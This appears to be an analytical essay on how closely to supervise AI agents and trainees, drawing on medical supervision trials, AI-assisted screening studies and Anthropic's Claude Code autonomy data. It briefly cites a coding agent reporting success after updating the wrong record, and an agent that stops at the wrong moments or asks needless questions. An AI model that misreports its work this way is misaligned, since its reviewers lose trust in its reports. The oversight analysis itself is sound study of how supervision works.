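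The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, a drop that could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate fell the most, which would be expected if that rate had been partly due to luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

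### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

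| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in Poland was 0.69, so a fall that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. The effect on the inexperienced doctors is harder to judge because they were still learning and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

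This was not an exact replication, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after the AI is removed.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against that explanation in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Half the examination rooms at their centre had AI, so doctors worked both with and without it for three years. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered only one centre, and three years of ordinary learning could hide some loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

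Okumura's group say in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the studies differ too much in period, population and method to support a definitive conclusion. The Polish result is best treated as a warning that later studies have not confirmed. Clinicians' concern goes well beyond the evidence. A US survey reported in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) found that 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Yet the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such a loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

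### Estimating the supervisor's competence

Even the possibility of skill loss affects how a company should allocate checking, because the earlier formulas treat the reviewer's catch rate as fixed. Suppose her catch rate falls from 80 to 60 percent. To keep the average loss before the first discovery below $10,000, the minimum audit rate rises from 6 to 8 percent for routine changes and from 42 to 56 percent for risky ones. Together, these audits would take all 40 of her weekly readings, up from 30. A company that tracks only the agent's record would see no reason to raise the audit rates.

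Handovers can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent repairs 75 percent of urgent database faults correctly, and the reviewer used to repair 90 percent. Handing her 100 of these faults then produced 15 more successful repairs than leaving them to the agent. If her success rate has since dropped to 70 percent, the same handover now produces 5 fewer.

The company should therefore keep a competence estimate for her too, and give recent results more weight. Planted faults can supply the data, though slowly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in her catch rate from 80 to 60 percent, the company needs about 80 planted faults from before the fall and 80 from after. At four a week, each set of 80 takes 20 weeks.

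Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the Polish study, recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI. If the reviewer catches 85 percent of faults with a screening model's flags but 50 percent without them, the company shouldn't rely on the higher figure when planning for the model's failure.

### Practice and partial automation

Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation. This is sensible, but they offer no evidence that it preserves skill. The Polish doctors did 47 percent of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice may work better when people learn what they missed, as they can with planted faults. Ten minutes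 of manual control did improve later monitoring, which is encouraging, but that finding concerned attention more than lasting skill.

Practice also takes time from checking. Two hours a week would reduce the reviewer's close readings from 40 to 36. Practice that kept her catch rate at 80 percent would increase the total faults caught only if her rate would fall below 72 percent without it. Practice might still be worthwhile for rare emergencies, which this calculation leaves out.

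Some skills may not be worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need that skill, because the newer technology can handle many of those complications. The code reviewer may never need to write routine code quickly again. But until another system can reliably stop faulty payment changes, she needs to be able to stop them herself.

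Another option is to automate only part of the task, so that the person stays involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that, in a simulated control task, automation helped most in normal conditions when it carried out decisions, but people recovered less well from failures when they no longer did this themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with a system that found and identified targets but left the pilot to decide whether to fire. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made that decision.

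These experiments support keeping people involved, but they don't settle which part of the task people should keep. Endsley and Kaber's results favour having people carry out the decision, while the 2014 meta-analysis suggests that they should choose the action. The nuclear simulator study leaves it unclear how much either arrangement would help experts.

For payment changes, the reviewer could choose between two or three designs before the agent writes any code. This would take a few minutes per change, and if the change later failed, she would already know how it was supposed to work. She also makes the final decision when she approves finished code, but she can do that without thinking about the design.

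## What happens when supervision is increased or reduced

If the value-of-review formula is right, closer checking should prevent many errors by weak subordinates and few by strong ones. To test this, researchers have to change the amount of supervision in real work and count the errors that follow. Hospitals are a good place for such tests because trainee doctors treat patients while still learning, and their seniors are supposed to give them more independence as they improve.

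### Entrusting a trainee with a task

Entrustment means deciding to let a trainee do a task with a given amount of supervision. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student who is about to question a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervising doctor can sit in, or can judge from the student's summary afterward whether the student asked the right questions. The doctor might decide differently if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain. The student would be just as skilled, but missing a heart problem would do far more harm than missing a cold.

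Training programmes grant independence for one kind of work at a time. They divide a specialty into entrustable professional activities, which *Integration of Entrustable Professional Activities with the Milestones for Emergency Medicine Residents* defines as pieces of work that a trainee may do unsupervised after showing the necessary competence. Managing a critically ill patient is one example. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* gives the most common scale for these decisions:

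| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, but not do the task |
| 2 | Do it under direct, proactive supervision |
| 3 | Do it with a supervisor quickly available on request |
| 4 | Do it with supervision from a distance or afterwards |
| 5 | Supervise more junior colleagues |

The first four levels resemble the stages Weber and Taneja propose for AI agents. Level 5 has no counterpart in their scheme, though a company that lets one model review another's work is in effect using Level 5.

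Level 3 works only if the trainee recognises when to call for help. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide to training medical physicists, therefore includes conduct as well as skill in the decision about how much supervision a trainee needs. Supervisors should ask whether the trainee will present results honestly, admit mistakes and know when to seek help. A coding agent that reports success after updating the wrong record would fail that test, even if it writes good code.

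Supervisors have no agreed rule for moving a trainee up a level. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports that there is no gold standard for the decision, and its checklist for observing trainees has no clear cut-off between levels. The ratings are also subjective. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* reports that they can reflect a supervisor's bias, and that supervisors who broadly agree about a trainee's performance may still rate it inconsistently. Two supervisors could therefore give the same trainee quite different amounts of freedom, and only the results for patients and trainees can show whose judgment was better.

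### Closer supervision on a hospital ward

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, ran a nine-month randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital. Each of 22 senior physicians supervised trainees under two arrangements, in random order. According to PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (2019), under standard supervision the senior physicians saw new patients with the trainees but discussed existing patients with them later in the day. Under closer supervision, they also joined the trainees' morning rounds of existing patients.

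The trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah (2017), defines an error as either preventable harm or a near miss. Five nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy reports for possible errors. Four doctors then classified each one without knowing which arrangement had been in place. The trial covered 1,259 patients, who spent 5,772 days in hospital between them:

| | Standard supervision | Closer supervision |
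|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Preventable harm per 1,000 patient-days | 80.0 | 70.9 |
| Time that interns (first-year trainees) spoke on rounds | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| Residents (more senior trainees) who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Seniors who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

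The error rate was 15 percent lower under closer supervision, but Finn and colleagues rightly conclude that the reduction was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). If closer supervision made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The trial may still have missed a real effect. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the true effect could be anything from about 35 percent fewer errors to about 11 percent more.

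Frank points out in *See One, Do One, Call Me Later* that Finn and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 40 percent, a figure they took from a study of how children's doctors hand over patients. If closer supervision prevents 15 percent of errors, a trial with this much uncertainty would find a significant result only about 23 percent of the time. It would need about five times as much data to have an 80 percent chance of finding one.

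A larger trial at the same hospital could still underestimate the benefit of added supervision elsewhere. The seniors were among the hospital's top-rated teachers, and the trial avoided the summer months, when new interns arrive. MDedge, a medical news site, adds that the hospital's training programme emphasises independence, so its trainees may have been more used to working alone than most. Even under standard supervision, a senior had already seen each patient with the trainees on admission, so the trial measured the value of a further check and provides little evidence about what would happen if seniors stopped checking.

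Closer supervision may also have affected the error count. A senior who joins the rounds might notice and record an error that the trainees alone would have missed. The nurses would then find a larger share of the errors made under closer supervision, which would make it look less effective than it was.

The seniors' higher ratings are weak evidence in the other direction, because the seniors knew which arrangement they were rating and had put more work into one of them. Frank notes that nearly all the harm was minor, and that patients' length of stay, transfers to intensive care and satisfaction were about the same. The seniors said they knew their patients better when they joined the rounds, but they were more likely to rate their work–life balance as poor.

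Whether the extra supervision is worthwhile depends on what else the seniors could do with the time. Trainees spent an average of 202 minutes discussing existing patients on rounds, whether or not a senior was there. If a team has 15 patients and closer supervision really prevents 16.5 errors per 1,000 patient-days, it prevents about one error every four days. Preventing each error therefore takes up to 14 hours of a senior's time, minus any time saved by not discussing the same patients later. That is a lot of time to prevent a minor error, but not a fatal one.

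### Senior doctors at night

Other trials have compared having a senior doctor in the building with having one available by phone. Over a year, Kerlin, Small and colleagues randomly assigned weeks to one arrangement or the other (*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, 2013). In some weeks, an intensivist, a senior doctor specialising in intensive care, was in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the rest, three residents staffed the unit at night and could phone the daytime specialists at home. The residents had to discuss every new admission and critical event with a more senior doctor within an hour, in person or by phone. On a typical night without an intensivist, the specialists at home got two calls, and so did the fellows, qualified doctors training in intensive care.

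Among 1,598 patients, 19 percent of those admitted when an intensivist was present died in the unit, compared with 18 percent of the others. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the plausible effect ranged from 10 percent fewer deaths to 28 percent more, so a large benefit is unlikely. Patients admitted when an intensivist was present did not leave the unit sooner either.

Kerlin and colleagues also tested the main prediction of competence matching, that closer supervision helps weaker subordinates more. They compared July to mid-September, when residents had just moved up a year, with the rest of the trial. The intensivist's presence made no clear difference to length of stay in either period. But the early period lasted only about ten weeks, and some of its results are too uncertain to be useful. The interval for readmissions to the unit, for example, ran from a 90 percent reduction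 to more than three times as many. The residents were also reasonably well trained and could call for help, so the comparison provides little evidence about how supervision affects truly weak subordinates.

The trial may have shown no benefit because specialists already ran the unit during the day, leaving little to improve at night. Handing patients to a different senior each evening may also have done enough harm to cancel out any benefit. Or well-trained residents who can phone for help may be good enough. If so, the trial is evidence that escalation can replace constant supervision when the subordinate knows when to call.

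Comparisons between hospitals fit the first of these explanations. Kerlin and colleagues describe an earlier study of 49 American intensive care units. Among the 22 where specialists did not routinely care for patients by day, units with a specialist at night had lower mortality. Having a specialist at night was not associated with lower mortality in the 27 units where specialists were always involved by day. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* draws the same distinction, and also cites a study in which fewer premature babies died after a unit introduced round-the-clock specialist care. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trial because hospitals that hire night specialists may differ in other ways. Still, it makes sense that night specialists would do more good where patients get less specialist attention by day.

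*The effect of nighttime intensivist staffing on mortality and length of stay*, a review for the American Thoracic Society, combined the trial with three non-randomised studies. The odds of death with a specialist at night were 0.99 times the odds without one, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.29. The review found similar results when it separated units by daytime staffing, though units with little daytime supervision may still benefit.

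Mortality is also an insensitive measure of errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Use of hospitalists on overnight shift doesn't change patient outcomes* reports on more than 6,000 patients admitted overnight to an ordinary medical department. In-hospital mortality was 1.1 percent before a senior doctor began supervising the residents at night and 0.9 percent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. If half the patients came in each period, about 33 died before the change and 27 after. The residents could have made many fewer mistakes without much effect on the number of deaths.

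### Evidence for closer supervision

Pooled studies link direct supervision by a senior to about a one-third lower risk of death for patients having surgery, and to about two-thirds fewer complications in other invasive procedures. However, many studies of supervision are small and not randomised, and hospitals with enough seniors to watch every operation may be safer for other reasons. *The effect of clinical supervision on patient and residency education outcomes* (2013), an appraisal of a review that favoured closer supervision, advises caution because the review may have missed relevant studies and those it included were of limited quality.

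The difference between surgery and ward rounds is plausible, though. A surgeon who is watching can stop a trainee from cutting in the wrong place, while a check an hour later would be too late. On a ward, a senior doctor who hears about a patient in the afternoon can often still change the morning's plan.

A study of emergency departments tried to find how long a trainee could safely work alone. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, used four years of records from three hospitals in Taiwan. They measured the time from a trainee's first order to the senior's first change or note, and compared patients whose trainee had worked alone for under 30 minutes with those whose trainee had worked alone for longer:

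| Time alone | Odds of returning within 72 hours, compared with under 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| 30–120 minutes | 1.03 (could be due to chance) |
| 120–210 minutes | 1.11 |
| Over 210 minutes | 1.26 |

Another result suggests caution in reading this as a safe limit of two hours. Patients whose trainee worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes had odds of dying within a week about a third lower than those whose senior stepped in sooner. This is probably not because waiting for a senior saves lives, but because seniors went first to the sickest patients and the statistical adjustment did not fully correct for that. Patients whose senior stepped in early tended to have faster heart rates and lower blood pressure, which is consistent with this explanation.

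That bias makes long periods alone look safer than they are, so the increase in return visits after two hours may understate the harm. But delays are also longer when a department is busy, and patients may then get worse care for reasons unrelated to supervision. A trial that randomly assigned seniors to step in after one hour or three would separate these explanations.

### Independence as an outcome

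Trainees eventually have to work without a supervisor, so hospitals also care about how much independence they get. Suppose closer supervision prevents 16 errors per 1,000 patient-days during one year of training. If the trainee learns less and makes one extra error per 1,000 patient-days in each of the next 30 years, closer supervision will have prevented 16 errors but led to 30 later ones. Finn and colleagues measured how independent trainees felt and how much they spoke, but we can't tell from either how well they would later work alone. A trainee who says little may still learn a lot by listening to a good senior for nine minutes.

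Closer supervision doesn't always make trainees feel less independent. In *Effects of increased overnight supervision on resident education, decision-making, and autonomy*, Haber, Lau and colleagues (2012) surveyed residents before and after they worked with a senior doctor who stayed in the hospital overnight. The residents' average rating for the adequacy of supervision rose from 3.65 to 4.30, but their rating for their own autonomy hardly changed, from 4.35 to 4.45. They also reported contacting seniors more often, with average frequency ratings rising from 1.75 to 2.76 before invasive tests and from 1.52 to 2.40 before giving drugs to raise blood pressure.

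In Kerlin and colleagues' trial, too, most of the residents who answered a survey said that the night specialist allowed them appropriate autonomy, though only 41 of 91 replied and the questions were worded positively. The result may differ from the ward trial's because residents could decide when to involve the senior at night, whereas on the morning rounds the senior was there for every patient. The hospitals and questions also differed, so this is only a guess, but a company could test it cheaply by comparing a reviewer who waits for questions with one who comments on everything.

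A simulation study suggests that what a supervisor does matters more than where she is. Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc (2012), in *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios*, randomly assigned 54 residents to treat a simulated emergency with a fellow at the bedside, immediately available or at a distance. Fellows often took control even from a distance. At the bedside, they sometimes left residents little to do beyond technical procedures, but they could also draw out more of the residents' reasoning, and they gave feedback sooner.

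Fellows who supervised from a distance had to rely on what the residents told them, so when a resident misread the patient's condition, the fellow's decisions got worse too. The study was qualitative and did not measure how often this happened. A code reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of a change faces the same risk.

Mookerjee, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision* that residents tend to want less supervision than seniors want to give. They describe a "backstage" approach in which the senior knows about every decision but leaves the residents to make them. They also write that randomised trials have shown no change in patient safety from excessive supervision. This overstates the evidence, because the ward trial did not rule out a 35 percent reduction in errors. The backstage approach is still attractive because a senior who knows about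 a decision can step in before it does harm, but following the case takes her almost as much time as directing it would.

Working alone doesn't prepare an AI agent for a later career, and it won't make the agent more competent unless someone uses the results to train it. Without that training, the only benefits of autonomy are the time it saves people and the extra work the agent gets done. The useful comparison is therefore between the time lighter checking saves the supervisor and the errors it lets through.

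### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared standard Swedish breast cancer screening with AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist read it or two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods, and later excluded 19 of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

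AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Reading every scan twice takes 200 readings per 100 women. If all readings take equally long, a 44 percent cut leaves 112, so about 88 women in every 100 had one reader and 12 had two.

The risk score estimates how likely a scan is to show cancer, not how good the first radiologist is. The scheme is like giving a second reviewer only the riskiest code changes. Every scan had at least one human reader, so the trial doesn't test what happens to work that no human reads.

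The trial is especially useful because it looked for errors that could have gone unnoticed with lighter checking. A cancer that the radiologists miss won't appear in the screening results, but it may cause symptoms later. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, because some develop after the screening. But random assignment should give both groups about the same number of these new cancers, so a large increase in missed cancers would show up as a difference between the groups.

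| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it narrowly did so. In the worst plausible case, AI-supported screening would lead to 18 percent more interval cancers, or about one more for every 3,000 women.

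Interval cancers are also a better test of hidden errors than the number of cancers found. Based on the sensitivities in the table, we can estimate that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, which matches the 29 percent increase that Lund University reports. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about that many, but they fell by only 11. Chance could account for part of the gap, but many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found or that would never have caused trouble. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may still help a woman. A company that judged its review system only by how many faults it found could similarly overestimate the system's value by counting trivial ones.

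The interval cancers after AI-supported screening also looked less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 without AI support, and 38 were large, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, so the results are encouraging but uncertain.

The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans for the radiologists, so it is impossible to know what the change from two readers to one did by itself. For instance, if sending most scans to one radiologist caused 20 cancers to be missed, but the marks helped radiologists find 96 more, the trial would still have shown a gain of 76. A hospital that adopts the whole system can rely on the trial's combined result, but a company that only gives low-risk work fewer reviewers can't, because its reviewers may not have anything like the marks.

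To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign scans to four groups: two readers without marks, two with marks, and the risk-based number of readers with and without marks. They would need a huge number of women because interval cancers are rare. Even this trial, with more than 105,000 women, only just ruled out a 20 percent increase. It also enrolled women for less than two years, so it provides little evidence of how well radiologists would read after a decade of relying on the marks.

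### How Claude Code users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, a coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users chose their level of supervision rather than being randomly assigned one. Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent.

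Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests that, as they gain experience, users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may lose little protection by giving up manual approval if they approve dangerous commands as readily as the paid testers later did.

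But a higher interruption rate could mean that users notice more errors or that there are more errors to notice. In this invented example, both experienced users interrupt 9 percent of turns:

| | New user | Experienced user who monitors better | Experienced user whose agent makes more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that need correcting | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Share of those the user catches | 50% | 90% | 50% |
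| Turns interrupted | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Turns with an error the user misses | 5% | 1% | 9% |

One of these users has cut missed errors by four-fifths, and the other has nearly doubled them. Anthropic acknowledges that the second outcome is possible because experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more human input.

Switching to automatic approval could also raise interruptions without any change in skill, because users who no longer approve each action can't correct the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt instead. For the switch to explain the whole rise, people would have to interrupt about 21 percent of turns with automatic approval and 1 percent without it. That difference is large, so the switch probably explains only part of the rise. Comparing new and experienced users with the same setting would better separate the effect of experience from that of the setting.

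The users may also differ. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and people who disliked its work may have left before reaching 50 sessions. Following the same people over time would show how much individuals change.

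Many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Others interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions are the same for new and experienced users, experienced users interrupt about 3 percent of turns to give context or corrections, and new users interrupt 1.6 percent.

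Anthropic's own employees changed in the opposite direction. From August to December 2025, their interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Masking is unlikely to explain the improvement, because people were stepping in less often. This is the result one would hope for when supervision falls because competence has risen. However, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the employees may have become better at giving instructions.

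Anthropic takes these results as evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also notes that the longest turns were far shorter than the 50 percent time horizon of nearly five hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, though it acknowledges the two figures are not directly comparable. The stronger evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January, without jumping at each new model release. This suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom, although product improvements or more ambitious tasks could also explain the growth.

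The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, a steeper increase than in human interruptions. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent) or to get approval before acting (11 percent).

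It is a good sign when an agent asks more questions on harder tasks, but it may still ask too few. If a complex task has four times as many gaps in its instructions as a simple one and the agent asks twice as many questions, the share of gaps it asks about is half as large. Anthropic also warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Counting the gaps, as Trinh and colleagues did in their benchmark, would show whether the agent's questions keep up with the difficulty of the work.

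People outside Claude Code seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. When customers' agents acted through Anthropic's API, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. Claude also made these classifications, and it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. If so, customers reduced supervision because the work was long, and the difference isn't evidence that their agents were better at complex work.
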